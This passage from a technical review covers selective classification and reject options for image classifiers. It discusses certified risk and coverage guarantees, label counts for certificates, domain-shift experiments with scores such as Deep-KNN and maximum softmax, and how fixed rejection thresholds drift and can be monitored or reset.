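### How the guarantees performed

Pugnana and colleagues also tested selection with guaranteed risk on 16 of the methods in their benchmark. They set δ to 0.001. The loosest target was the error rate of always guessing the most common class, and the others were a half, a fifth and a tenth of that rate.

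Every method's selective risk averaged far below the target at the two loosest settings. Results varied widely at the strictest. A deep ensemble's selective risk averaged 32% of the target, but its coverage fell to 48%, from 97% at the loosest target. The loss-prediction method's selective risk averaged almost three times the target. Pugnana and colleagues conclude that the algorithm often fails when the target is strict.

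A violation of that size is hard to reconcile with a 99.9% guarantee. One possible explanation is that the algorithm's last step returns a threshold even if its bound is above the target, and the guarantee covers only the bound. With a strict target and a poor score, there may be no threshold that passes, and an operator who ignores the returned bound would then use a threshold that the data do not support. *Learn then Test* returns no threshold in this situation.

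### Certifying acceptance as well as risk

A system can meet any limit on selective risk by accepting almost no inputs. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) therefore pairs this limit with a guarantee on how often the system acts.

*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) jointly certifies an upper bound on selective risk and lower bounds on the share of inputs accepted and on utility. Utility is the average value of the accepted outputs minus a penalty for each rejection. The certificate combines the risk limit, coverage requirement and rejection penalty of the three classical problems. The method computes all the bounds for every candidate setting and, among those that pass, picks the one with the highest guaranteed utility. If none passes, it reports that the request is infeasible.

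The guarantee requires at least

n = 32·ln(32m/δ) / π_min

labeled inputs, where m is the number of candidate settings and π_min is the lowest acceptable coverage. With 35 settings, δ = 0.05 and a minimum coverage of 1%, n is about 32,000. Raising the minimum coverage to 10% reduces n to about 3,200, because a larger share of the labeled inputs then counts toward the estimate of risk.

Yu and Liu tested the method on ImageNet with 33,000 labeled images and a risk limit of 5%. The highest coverage it could certify was 27.5%, 80.5% and 82.9% for three networks of increasing size. These figures are not comparable with single-label accuracy, because the system could return sets of labels. A simple comparison method certified nothing, but a stronger version of it matched the new method's maximum coverage on all three networks. At lower coverages, the new method certified more settings and gave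 tighter bounds on risk. On a scene-labeling task with only 1,500 labeled images, too few for the guarantee to apply, the simple method did better.

### How many labels a certificate needs

A valid test is of little use if a good system usually fails it. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate the probability that a system passes, which they call availability. The exact test allows a maximum number of errors in a sample of n accepted inputs, and availability is the probability that a system makes no more than that number, given its true error rate.

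In the earlier example, 179 accepted photos could contain at most 11 errors and still pass. If the true error rate is 5%, the chance of 11 or fewer errors is 81%. Priye and colleagues give 179 as the number for an 80% chance of passing with a 10% limit and δ = 0.05.

Operators often want a separate guarantee for each group, such as each animal species or each type of patient. If all the guarantees must hold together, each of J groups has to pass at the stricter level δ/J:

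| Groups | True error rate | Accepted labeled inputs needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

The number of accepted inputs needed per group grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of groups. The total grows much faster, and fifty groups need 22,500 accepted inputs. The distance between the true error rate and the limit matters even more, because the sample size grows roughly with the inverse square of that distance. Raising the true error rate from 5% to 9% reduces the distance from five points to one, which accounts for a 25-fold increase in sample size. Most of the remaining increase arises because the number of errors varies more at higher error rates.

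Only accepted inputs count toward these figures. A system that accepts 40% of its inputs needs about 450 labeled inputs to get 179 accepted ones. The number accepted also varies by chance. With 58 labeled inputs and a coverage of 50%, the expected number accepted is 29, just enough to certify a perfect classifier, but a sample will have at least that many only 55% of the time.

Priye and colleagues applied the method to four existing systems, with δ = 0.10. The table shows the average share of inputs for which they could certify the error rate:

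| System | Accuracy without rejection | 20% limit | 10% limit | 10% limit in every group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model choosing software tools | 83% | 79% | 17% | 9% (4 groups) |
| Comment moderation | 89% | 100% | 97% | 85% (5 groups) |
| Skin-lesion classification | 86% | 100% | 52% | 46% (7 groups) |
| Film recommendation | 76% | 65% | 32% | 4% (18 groups) |

Splitting the inputs into more groups can raise coverage, because each group gets its own threshold. For film recommendation with a 20% limit, using two groups raised certified coverage from 65% to 79%. With all 18 groups, coverage fell to 47% because many groups had too few labels.

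These certificates apply only to inputs from the same source as the labeled sample, so a certificate based on data from familiar camera sites does not bound the error rate at a new site.

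## What happened when the region was tested on new domains

An operator can apply the 95th-percentile rule at a new camera site without labels from that site. Müller and colleagues tested the rule on unfamiliar data in 2,592 experiments with image classifiers from the early 2020s.

### The experiment

They used six image collections, each with several domains. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) gives the sizes of five of them:

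| Collection | Classes | Domains | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 | Art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 9,991 |
| VLCS | 5 | Photos from four older collections (Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007) | 10,729 |
| OfficeHome | 65 | Art, clip art, product photos, real-world photos | 15,588 |
| TerraIncognita | 10 | Four camera-trap sites from the data of Beery and colleagues | 24,788 |
| DomainNet | 345 | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photos, sketches | 586,575 |

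The sixth, SVIRO, contains synthetic images of the rear seats of cars, and each of its ten domains is a different car model. The six collections have 32 domains in total. Müller and colleagues left out each domain in turn and trained nine classifiers on the other domains in its collection, which gave 288 networks.

Three of the nine classifiers, a convolutional network and two kinds of transformer, had ordinary training. The other six used training methods meant to make a classifier robust to new domains. GroupDRO, for example, gives more weight to the training domain with the highest loss, and Mixup trains on blends of pairs of images. One of the six, VREx, failed to converge on DomainNet.

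For each network, the researchers computed nine scores and set α95 on the ID validation set. They then measured coverage on the left-out domain and compared accuracy on the accepted images with accuracy on the whole domain (OOD-gain) and on all ID images (ID-gain).

### What the theory assumes

A_OOD(α) is the accuracy on accepted inputs from the new domain. Müller and colleagues call a score admissible if A_OOD(α) decreases as α rises for every distribution that differs from the familiar one by a mild covariate shift.

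This requirement is weak because A_OOD(α) is a running average, which falls whenever the classifier is less accurate on the newly accepted inputs than its average so far. Suppose three equally large groups of inputs, in order of score, have accuracies of 95%, 70% and 80%. The running average falls from 95% to 82.5% to 81.7%, although the score ranks the last two groups in the wrong order. The word "mild" is also undefined here, so a defender of a score can explain any failure by calling the shift too strong.

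For an admissible score, they prove two statements:

- As α grows without limit, A_OOD(α) approaches A_OOD, the accuracy on the whole new domain.
- Suppose there is a threshold α* such that, at every α up to α*, the accepted ID and OOD inputs have the same support (the same inputs can occur in both) and the classifier is equally accurate on both. Then A_OOD(α) ≥ A_ID for every α below α*, where A_ID is the accuracy on all ID data.

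The first statement holds because a high enough threshold accepts everything. The proof of the second is one line:

A_OOD(α) = A_ID(α) ≥ A_ID.

The equality holds by the assumption of equal accuracy. The inequality follows from the definition of admissibility, applied to the familiar data. A_ID(α) falls toward A_ID as α rises, so it is never below A_ID. Equal support ensures that some inputs from the new domain lie inside the region, since otherwise A_OOD(α) would be undefined.

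The assumption covers most of what an operator wants to know, which is whether the classifier is as accurate on accepted photos from a new site as on accepted familiar ones. Nobody can check this without labels from the new site. If we assume it, the only thing left to prove is a fact about familiar data.

Covariate shift and equal support do not guarantee equal accuracies. Suppose the region at α95 contains clear photos, which the classifier labels with 99% accuracy, and dim photos, which have higher scores and an accuracy of 80%. Accuracy inside the region is 97.1% if 90% of the accepted familiar photos are clear, but 81.9% if only 10% of the accepted photos from a new site are clear. The region contains 95% of familiar photos, so accuracy on all familiar photos, A_ID, is at least 92%. Accuracy on the accepted photos from the new site is therefore at least ten points lower than A_ID.

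The score in this example is admissible, and the second statement holds for it. A stricter threshold that accepts only clear photos gives 99% at both sites. But the theory doesn't show how to find such a threshold, and α95 may be far above it.

### Accuracy and coverage at α95

The table shows median results for two of the nine scores. Gains are in percentage points.

| Collection | Deep-KNN: OOD-gain | ID-gain | Coverage | Maximum softmax: OOD-gain | ID-gain | Coverage |
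|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | +11 | 0 | 66% | +7 | −4 | 84% |
| VLCS | +2 | −9 | 87% | +2 | −10 | 93% |
| OfficeHome | +8 | −13 | 82% | +8 | −12 | 84% |
| TerraIncognita | +32 | −8 | 37% | +4 | −38 | 85% |
| DomainNet | +4 | −6 | 85% | +3 | −8 | 94% |
| SVIRO | +4 | 0 | 28% | +4 | 0 | 60% |

Rejecting images outside the region improved median accuracy in all six collections, but in four of them the accepted answers were still clearly less accurate than the classifier's answers on familiar data.

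TerraIncognita has the sharpest contrast. Accuracy at a left-out camera site was about 40 points below ID accuracy. The Deep-KNN region recovered 32 of those points but rejected about 630 of every 1,000 photos, which a biologist would then have to label. The maximum softmax region would reject only about 150, but the accepted labels would be barely more reliable than the classifier's labels for all the photos. On PACS, the median accuracy inside the Deep-KNN region equaled ID accuracy, and the region rejected about a third of the images.

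Results varied widely around the medians. For Deep-KNN, the middle 90% of results across the TerraIncognita sites and classifiers ranged from 12 to 51 points in OOD-gain and from 13% to 52% in coverage.

ViM did about as well as Deep-KNN, and the logit-based scores did about as well as maximum softmax. The Mahalanobis score, the Gaussian mixture model and PCA reconstruction error did much worse. Their median OOD-gain was at most 2 points on PACS and 1 point on OfficeHome. On DomainNet it was −1 for all three, so their accepted answers were slightly less accurate than those on the whole domain.

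### Estimating accuracy outside the region

Müller and colleagues do not report accuracy on the rejected images, but we can use the accuracy identity to estimate how much it differs from accuracy inside the region. The difference is the OOD-gain divided by the share of images rejected. For Deep-KNN on TerraIncognita, this is 32/0.63, or 51 points. For maximum softmax, it is 4/0.15, or 27 points.

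These figures are rough because the identity holds for a single network, while the table gives separate medians for gain and coverage, which may come from different networks. For any one network, OOD-gain minus ID-gain equals A_ID − A_OOD, whatever the score. On TerraIncognita, however, subtracting the medians gives 40 points for Deep-KNN, 42 for maximum softmax and 35 for the Gaussian mixture model, a spread of 7 points.

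Medians for each camera site mix fewer networks:

| Left-out site | Deep-KNN: OOD-gain | Coverage | Estimated difference | Maximum softmax: OOD-gain | Coverage | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L100 | +34 | 31% | 49 | +4 | 84% | 25 |
| L38 | +30 | 45% | 55 | +6 | 83% | 35 |
| L43 | +23 | 44% | 41 | +3 | 91% | 33 |
| L46 | +42 | 14% | 49 | +4 | 78% | 18 |

The softmax estimates are less certain because softmax rejected few photos. At L43, rounding the gain to a whole number can put the estimate anywhere from 28 to 39 points.

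If a network labels half of the photos from a new site correctly, the medians for the whole collection imply an accuracy of about 82% inside the Deep-KNN region and 31% outside it. For softmax, the figures would be 54% and 27%. The rejected photos are about equally hard in both cases, but softmax also accepts most of the photos the network gets wrong.

On PACS the order reverses, with an estimated difference of 32 points for Deep-KNN and 44 for softmax. Deep-KNN still had the larger gain there because it rejected twice as many images as softmax.

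### Coverage was a poor guide to accuracy

An operator at a new site can see what share of the photos the region accepts, but the results for individual domains show that a high share is not a reliable good sign. All figures in this table are medians for Deep-KNN.

| Left-out domain | Coverage | OOD-gain | ID-gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabelMe (VLCS) | 98% | 0 | −27 |
| Caltech101 (VLCS) | 93% | +2 | +13 |
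| Photos (DomainNet) | 92% | +3 | +5 |
| Quick drawings (DomainNet) | 78% | +3 | −48 |
| Clip art (OfficeHome) | 69% | +14 | −28 |
| Tiguan (SVIRO) | 43% | +1 | 0 |
| Tesla (SVIRO) | 5% | +21 | 0 |

The clearest failure was on LabelMe. With Deep-KNN, the region accepted 98% of the LabelMe images, compared with 95% of the validation images, so by that score LabelMe looked slightly more familiar than the validation data. Yet accuracy on the accepted images was 27 points below ID accuracy. None of the nine scores did much better, with coverages from 94% to 99% and ID-gains of −26 or −27. For the convolutional network with ordinary training, Müller and colleagues also tried other thresholds with four of the scores, but none raised accuracy to the ID level.

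The shift in VLCS is subtle, from one photo collection to another, and scores of this type are bad at detecting subtle shifts. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) applied scores that need no retraining to the features of a vision transformer, and found that they performed poorly when the shift was small. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier explain that a score fails when the classifier's features place an unfamiliar image among the familiar classes, for instance because the classifier relies on a texture, color or background that the image shares with one of them. Differences in how the four collections assign labels could also make a score fail, because no score depends on the labels.

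Müller and colleagues call the LabelMe result extremely rare, which is fair if they mean that no threshold works. Large accuracy shortfalls at the α95 threshold were more common. For quick drawings, maximum softmax accepted 94% of the images, almost the same rate as for ID data, but accuracy on them was 51 points below ID accuracy.

SVIRO has the opposite problem. On images of the Tiguan, the classifiers were within about one percentage point of their in-distribution accuracy before any rejection. Deep-KNN still rejected 57% of the images, and the estimated accuracy on those was only about 2 points lower than on the accepted ones. The region discarded mostly correct answers because a new car interior looks unfamiliar even when the classifier handles it well.

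On the Tesla images, Deep-KNN accepted a median of 5% and matched ID accuracy, while softmax accepted 35% and was only 1 point short of it. However, softmax's results varied far more between networks. The middle 90% of its ID-gains ran from −28 to 0, compared with −1 to 0 for Deep-KNN.

### Equal percentiles, unequal coverage

At α95, the scores accept very different shares of a new domain, so the score with the highest accuracy may simply be the one that rejects the most samples.

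Müller and colleagues plotted accuracy against coverage, averaged over the classifiers, at all thresholds for ViM, maximum logit and the Gaussian mixture model. On TerraIncognita at α95, ViM had an OOD-gain of 28 points at 41% coverage, and maximum logit had 5 points at 85%. Over the full curves, however, the two had a similar trade-off between accuracy and coverage. Maximum logit was slightly better on PACS, and neither was clearly better on TerraIncognita. The Gaussian mixture model was worse than both.

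Most of ViM's advantage at α95 therefore came from where its threshold fell on the curve. A stricter threshold on maximum logit would have given similar accuracy at similar coverage, but an operator can't draw these curves without labels from the new domain. For someone who has to use α95, ViM does give more reliable answers on TerraIncognita, but this doesn't show that it is better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

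The threshold depends on how the validation scores are spread, which may explain why Deep-KNN and ViM accepted so few images on TerraIncognita and SVIRO. In both collections, all images from one domain share a background, a camera's fixed view or a car's interior. Validation images therefore have close neighbors in the training set, which makes their distance scores, and the 95th percentile of those scores, very low. An image with a different background can score above that threshold even if the animal or passenger in it is easy to recognize.

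Moving the threshold a little made less difference. Müller and colleagues also tried other percentiles close to the 95th, and the comparison between the scores came out much the same.

### Adding unknown classes

The results so far are for a closed world, but Müller and colleagues also built open-world versions of 16 test domains by adding images from unknown classes, raising their share of the test set in steps from 0% to 25%. They added sketches of other objects, such as ambulances and alarm clocks, to the PACS sketches, and photos of elephants, giraffes and horses to the images from the camera-trap sites.

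If the region rejects images of unknown classes, the OOD-gain should rise when they are added. Suppose a classifier is right on 60% of the known-class images in a new domain and on 70% of those the region accepts, a gain of 10 points. If unknown classes then make up a quarter of the test set, accuracy over all images falls to 45%. A region that rejects every unknown image keeps its accuracy at 70%, so the gain rises to 25 points. If the region accepts unknown images as readily as known ones, accuracy inside it falls to 52.5% and the gain shrinks to 7.5 points.

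OOD-gain rose the most for ViM as the share of unknown classes grew. Maximum logit and maximum softmax were worse at keeping unknown classes out of the region. In a regression that allowed for differences between collections and domains, ViM was the only score whose gain grew significantly faster than the others'. Deep-KNN showed the same trend, but its results varied too much for the trend to be statistically significant.

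With unknown classes at 25%, the researchers tested how well each score separated familiar images from three groups in the new domain: correctly labeled images, wrongly labeled images and images of unknown classes. Deep-KNN and ViM separated wrongly labeled images well from familiar data, but they also gave high scores to many correctly labeled images, which matches their high accuracy and low coverage at α95. Logit-based scores missed more errors but kept more correct answers.

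The camera-trap version of the test is probably too easy. Its elephants and giraffes come from the photo domain of PACS, so they differ from the other test images in style as well as species, and a score could reject them for style alone. An unseen species photographed by the same camera, such as a porcupine, would be harder to reject. In the UIMNET benchmark, where the unseen classes came from the same collection as the familiar ones, the 95th-percentile rule accepted most of the unseen images.

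### Training for robustness did not improve the region

Müller and colleagues found that none of the six robust training methods was consistently and significantly more accurate inside the competence region than the convolutional network with ordinary training. An improvement would be expected if a method made the network's features less sensitive to changes of domain. None of the methods had a consistent and significant advantage on the whole new domain either, so the lack of improvement was not limited to the region.

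*MADOD* (2024) reports a related result for detecting unknown classes in unseen domains, using PACS, VLCS and TerraIncognita among other datasets. Methods designed for domain generalization with unknown classes did not consistently beat ordinary domain-generalization methods. The paper's new training method beat both groups in many of the comparisons.

Pretraining may matter more than training methods designed for robustness. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) compares a convolutional network trained from scratch with a transformer from CLIP, which was pretrained on a huge number of captioned images. Across the five collections in the table of sizes above, the convolutional network averaged 28.0% accuracy on new domains and the CLIP network averaged 73.6%. The two also differ in architecture, so pretraining is not the only possible cause of the gap.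 On TerraIncognita, the CLIP network reached only 50.7%, so a camera-trap operator would need a reject option as much as before.

### A threshold aimed at familiar accuracy

α95 fixes how many familiar images the region rejects and leaves accuracy to chance. Müller and colleagues also tried to set a threshold that would preserve ID accuracy in the new domain:

1. On labeled ID data, fit a curve that gives the probability of error at each value of the score, and force it to rise with the score.
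2. Replace each score by its probability of error. The order of the inputs stays the same.
3. Accept an input if this probability is at most 1 − A_ID, the classifier's overall error rate on ID data.

On ID data, every accepted input then has an estimated chance of error no higher than the overall error rate, so accuracy inside the region should be at least A_ID. It will usually be much higher, because most accepted inputs have an estimated chance of error far below that limit. In Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 test, the overall error rate was 7.1%. This rule would accept roughly the first 8,000 images in the ranking, which had an error rate of 1.2%. A shift could therefore lower accuracy inside the region by about six points before it fell below its target.

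With ViM, accuracy inside the region reached ID accuracy in most of the new domains, but coverage was low. With maximum logit, coverage was higher, but accuracy was often below ID accuracy, for example on TerraIncognita. In a few domains, accuracy was far below that level. Müller and colleagues call the approach tentative.

Failures like these are unavoidable for any threshold set on ID data, because the fitted curve describes how the score relates to errors in the familiar domains, and that relation can change in a new one. On LabelMe, better fitting could not have helped, because no threshold on the tested scores reached ID accuracy.

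On TerraIncognita, at least, maximum logit seems to have done worse than ViM because the threshold set from the ID data was too lenient. The curves from Müller and colleagues show similar trade-offs for the two scores there, so a stricter limit on maximum logit would probably have done about as well as ViM. Müller and colleagues instead suggest that logits may not contain enough information for a suitable region.

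### Images of pure noise

In a much more extreme test, Pugnana and colleagues evaluated 16 selective classifiers, trained on each of 20 image collections, on images in which every pixel had a random value. No label is right for such an image, so ideal coverage is zero.

No method rejected all the noise images on every collection. The best was an ensemble of ten networks that used the entropy of their combined predictions as its score. Averaged over the collections, it accepted 46% of the noise images when its threshold was set to accept 99% of familiar data, and 15% when the threshold was set to accept 70%. When the same ensemble used its average softmax confidence as the score, it accepted 70% and 22% at those two settings.

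With networks trained on house numbers, most methods rejected nearly all the noise at the five lowest coverage targets, but with networks trained on microscope images of tissue, most accepted nearly all of it at every target. Only the entropy ensemble and the loss-prediction method rejected all of it. The loss-prediction method had been among the worst at finding ordinary errors, so how well a method rejected noise was no evidence of how well it found ordinary errors.

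The test shows that a network can stay confident about inputs that any person would recognize as unfamiliar. The 16 methods take their scores from the network's outputs or from an added output trained for rejection. None of them measures distance to the training data, so the test doesn't show how Deep-KNN or ViM would handle noise.

### Newer networks

The classifiers in the 2023 experiment are now several generations old. Later studies tested some of its conclusions on newer networks, but they mostly used full risk-coverage curves or unknown classes instead of testing the 95th-percentile rule again on left-out domains.

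For known classes, the results give little support to the idea that Deep-KNN ranks errors better. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) tested a CLIP model and EVA, a large network trained on the ImageNet labels, on ordinary ImageNet images, alone or mixed with newly collected photos, sketches or corrupted images. The table shows AURC (lower is better), averaged over the four test sets.

| Score | CLIP | EVA |
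|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 11.5% | 5.4% |
| Deep-KNN | 13.1% | 5.6% |
| Energy | 24.8% | 9.9% |
| Logit margin | 7.4% | 4.1% |
| Distance comparison plus logit margin | 6.4% | 4.0% |

Deep-KNN did worse than maximum softmax on CLIP and about as well on EVA, where it was better only on the sketch test set. It did much worse than maximum softmax (21.3% against 13.9%) for a language model that rated Amazon reviews from new users. These results agree with the full curves from 2023, in which feature scores mostly lost the large advantage they had at α95.

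The method in the last row of the table combines several scores, as Müller and colleagues suggested at the end of their paper. Its distance part gives an incompetence score of log u − log v, where u is the input's distance to nearby training images that the classifier labels correctly and v is its distance to nearby training images that the classifier gets wrong. An image close to known errors gets a high score even if it resembles the training data. Plain Deep-KNN cannot give such an image a high score.

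Heng and Soh derive this score from a ratio, p_c(x)/p_w(x), which compares how common inputs like x are among those the classifier gets right and among those it gets wrong. If r(x) is the probability of error on x, the ratio equals (1 − r(x))/r(x) times a constant, so it ranks inputs in the same order as Chow's rule. In practice, the score is difficult to use because it requires training images that the classifier gets wrong, and a network that fits its training set closely has few of them.

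*Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) also reports that rejecting unfamiliar images significantly improved accuracy. Its method measures how dense the training data is around each image in a feature space, and discards predictions in sparse areas.

Confidence remained unreliable under shift in newer networks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines models pretrained for satellite and aerial images. On clean data, their confidence was related to whether they were right, but under the tested shifts it was no longer a reliable basis for deferring images to a person. Averaged over 15 models, 9.9% of test images were confident errors whose internal features had also drifted strongly. The share was 14% for models pretrained on Earth-observation data and 6% for those pretrained on ordinary photos, so pretraining closer to the task did not protect against these errors. A confidence threshold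 cannot catch them without also rejecting many correct answers. A score based on features might do better, because the features had drifted.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes the same trend in simpler data, two crescent-shaped classes of points that the researcher sheared, rotated or shifted. As the change grew, the inputs the classifier accepted were less and less likely to be the easy ones.

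Feature scores kept more of their advantage on unknown classes. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares scores on DINOv2, a transformer that learned its features from unlabeled images. At thresholds that accepted 95% of the familiar data, ImageNet, a nearest-neighbor score accepted 28% of images from other collections, and maximum logit accepted 46%. Both scores used the same classifier, which was 86% accurate on ImageNet.

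Accepting even 28% of images that have no right answer is a lot, and many networks accept more. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports an average of 66.5% at the same operating point, over 14 networks and three OOD collections. Acceptance was above 60% with each of maximum logit, energy and entropy.

CLIP seems to separate unknown classes better than older networks do. *Open Horizons* (2025) instead sets the threshold to reject 95% of images from unknown classes. At that threshold, two convolutional networks kept fewer than 16% of the images from known classes, while a CLIP network kept between 48% and 62%, depending on the score. Energy was the best score on CLIP, but it came last in Heng and Soh's tests, where all the classes were known.

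*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) finds that rankings of OOD scores do not transfer between CLIP and two newer models of the same type, so an operator can't assume that a score will rank the same on a different network.

Lost coverage also remains a problem. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that when the style or quality of the images changes, the scores of known classes spread out, and some move closer to the scores of unknown classes. A threshold strict enough to reject the unknown classes would also reject those known-class images.

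## Why a fixed threshold drifts and how it can be reset

The value of α95 stays fixed after validation, so it accepts 95% of inputs only while their scores keep the distribution they had on the validation set. Write P_new for probabilities in the data that arrive after deployment, and r(x) for the chance that the classifier is wrong on input x. Then

coverage = P_new(s(X) ≤ α95),

and accuracy inside the region is the average of 1 − r(X) over the new inputs with s(X) ≤ α95. Coverage depends only on which inputs arrive. Accuracy also depends on r(x), and therefore on the correct labels, which the operator usually doesn't have.

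### Four kinds of change

Under covariate shift, new kinds of input appear but the correct label for each input stays the same. Coverage and accuracy can then each rise or fall. In the domain tests by Müller and colleagues, median coverage with Deep-KNN fell to 37% at unseen camera sites but rose to 98% on the LabelMe photos, where accuracy also fell.

A new mix of classes has a more predictable effect. If class j makes up a share π_j of the inputs, the region accepts a share c_j of that class, and the classifier is right on a share a_j of those it accepts, then

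coverage = Σ π_j c_j,  accuracy inside = Σ π_j c_j a_j / Σ π_j c_j.

Suppose 90% of the validation photos show coyotes and 10% show bobcats. The region accepts 98% of the coyote photos and 68% of the bobcat photos, and the classifier is right on 95% of the accepted coyotes and 60% of the accepted bobcats. Overall, coverage is 95% and accuracy inside the region is 92%. At a site with equal numbers of the two animals, coverage falls to 83% and accuracy to 81%, even if each species looks the same as before.

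Unknown classes can greatly reduce accuracy with little effect on coverage. Suppose the region accepts 95% of photos of known species and 60% of photos of unknown species, and the classifier correctly labels 90% of the accepted photos of known species. If unknown species make up a fifth of the photos at a new site, coverage falls from 95% to 88%, and accuracy inside the region falls from 90% to 78%.

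Labels can also change while the inputs stay the same. Suppose a moderation team decides that a kind of insult it used to allow now counts as abuse. Some of the classifier's right answers then become wrong. If this happens to the answers for a tenth of the accepted comments, accuracy inside the region falls from 90% to 80% while coverage stays at 95%.

The score depends only on the input and the classifier. Neither has changed here, so every comment keeps its old score, and the rejection rate and all other statistics of the scores stay the same. A better score would not help, because no function of the inputs alone can reflect a change in their labels.

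### How far thresholds have drifted

Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured drift in 96 settings covering images, text and documents, using nearest-neighbor distance as the score. A threshold meant to reject 10% of in-distribution inputs rejected 19.4% on average, nearly doubling the number someone would have to check. The rejection rate ranged from 1.3 to 2.2 times the intended rate, depending on the type of network. A threshold taken from held-out test data rejected 10.0%.

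The features had changed mainly in their spread, not their averages. Correcting the averages alone recovered none of the gap. Correcting the spread as well recovered about 75% of it with the true test distribution, but only about 38% with estimates from the incoming data.

Balachandran set the threshold from training data, arguing that an operator has no other data. Part of the excess may therefore come from the same error that training scores caused in the *SelectiveNet* tests, rather than from any change in the world.

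Priye and colleagues measured how accuracy changes under a fixed threshold when the share of out-of-scope requests grows. They used a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant, where out-of-scope requests are those that match none of the tasks the assistant supports. These made up 6.25% of the evaluation pool, and the target was 90% accuracy on accepted requests. When their share rose to 30%, accuracy with the old threshold fell to 75.3%.

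### Monitoring the rejection rate

An operator can count rejections without any labels. If the threshold is set on 1,000 validation inputs and applied to a batch of 1,000 independent new inputs from the same source, the rejection rate averages 5% with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. A batch with 8% rejections is therefore strong evidence of a change.

The rejection rate measures only the share of scores that cross the threshold, so a monitor can also compare the whole distribution of recent scores with a stored reference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic does this by comparing, at each value, the share of recent scores below it with the share of reference scores below it, and taking the largest difference.

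*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this monitor on four classifiers that judge whether a prompt is harmful. Each of 800 runs used 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a different kind. In 86.8% of runs, the monitor raised its alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts. The other runs failed because of false alarms, and none missed the change altogether.

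Most of the new prompts were harmful, so the new mix of classes may have triggered the monitor's alarms. The alarms don't show that the classifier became less accurate. Variety among harmless prompts can also cause alarms. When Leong gave one classifier harmless prompts from five sources, including computer code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. A reference sample that represents the real traffic should reduce these false alarms.

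Gradual changes are harder to detect. In a simulation, the monitor needed about 20% of the prompts to be of the new kind before it detected the change 80% of the time. A cumulative-sum monitor, which adds up small deviations, reached the same detection rate with 4% new prompts, but took about 930 prompts to do so.

Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, try to test for a loss of accuracy directly, without labels from the new source:

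1. On labeled familiar data, fit a model that predicts from several scores whether the classifier is right.
2. Average the predicted probabilities over a familiar test set and over the new data.
3. Test whether the new average is less than a chosen margin below the old one.

The null hypothesis is that accuracy has fallen by more than the margin, so the filter returns "suitable" only when there is strong evidence against such a fall, and "inconclusive" otherwise. On a set of land-use images, the filter detected falls of more than 3% with 100% accuracy.

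This works only if the predicted probabilities are also accurate in the new source. Pouget and colleagues point out that nobody can ensure this without assumptions about how the two sources differ. One workable assumption is that the new data are a subgroup of the old, because the operator can then check the probabilities within many subgroups of the old data. The filter cannot detect a change in the labels alone, since the scores and predicted probabilities stay the same.

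### Recomputing the percentile on new data

The simplest reset is to score a sample of unlabeled new inputs and set the threshold at their 95th percentile. This brings coverage back to about 95%, but it may do little for accuracy. At the new camera sites of Beery and colleagues, where overall accuracy was 59%, accuracy at 95% coverage would be only 62% even if every rejected input were one the model got wrong.

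A reset can undo the benefit of a strict threshold. The Deep-KNN region gained 32 points of accuracy on the camera-trap photos by rejecting 63% of them, and raising the threshold until the region accepted 95% would remove almost all of that gain. Resetting makes more sense where the classifier is still accurate and the region rejects correct predictions, as with the unfamiliar car interiors in SVIRO.

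The sample used to reset the threshold has to include rejected inputs. If an operator recomputes the percentile from accepted inputs only, each reset rejects another 5% of them. After ten resets, coverage would be 0.95¹¹, or 57%, even if the data had never changed.

Unknown classes in the sample can raise the new threshold too far. If they make up 10% of the sample and have the highest scores, the 95th percentile falls in the middle of them. The new threshold then accepts every familiar input and half of the unknown ones.

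Balachandran's method allows for such contamination, but its purpose is to limit how many familiar inputs the system rejects. If a share π of the new inputs is contamination, then for any threshold τ,

P_new(s > τ) ≥ (1 − π)·P_familiar(s > τ).

To reject at most a share a of familiar inputs, it is enough to set the threshold τ so that the system rejects a share a(1 − π) of all new inputs, where π is the share of new inputs that are contaminating. For a = 5% and π = 10%, that is 4.5%. The limit on rejected familiar inputs holds whatever the contaminating inputs score, but if they have the highest scores, the system still accepts 55% of them.

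The operator can assume an upper limit for π, the share of unfamiliar inputs, or estimate π from p-values calculated against the old reference scores. About half of the p-values of familiar inputs should exceed 0.5. If only 40% of the p-values of new inputs do, the estimate of π is 1 − 0.4/0.5, or 20%. Drift that raises the scores of familiar inputs also raises this estimate, so the system rejects fewer inputs. The method also adds a margin for sampling error.

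Balachandran tested the method in 1,695 runs with substantial drift and at most 10% contamination. The method rejected 4.2% of familiar inputs on average and never more than 7.5%, against a limit of 10%. In the median run, it caught 67% as many unfamiliar inputs as a threshold set on data known to be familiar.

Some detectors also add new inputs to their reference data based on their own decisions, so their errors can reinforce themselves. Balachandran studied a detector that stores inputs it classifies as unfamiliar and gives high scores to similar inputs. When a share ρ of the stored inputs was actually familiar, the familiar share of the next additions was approximately u + vρ, with measured values of about 0.05 for u and 0.947 for v. The stored share settles where the two shares are equal, at ρ = u/(1 − v), which means about 94% of the stored inputs are actually familiar.

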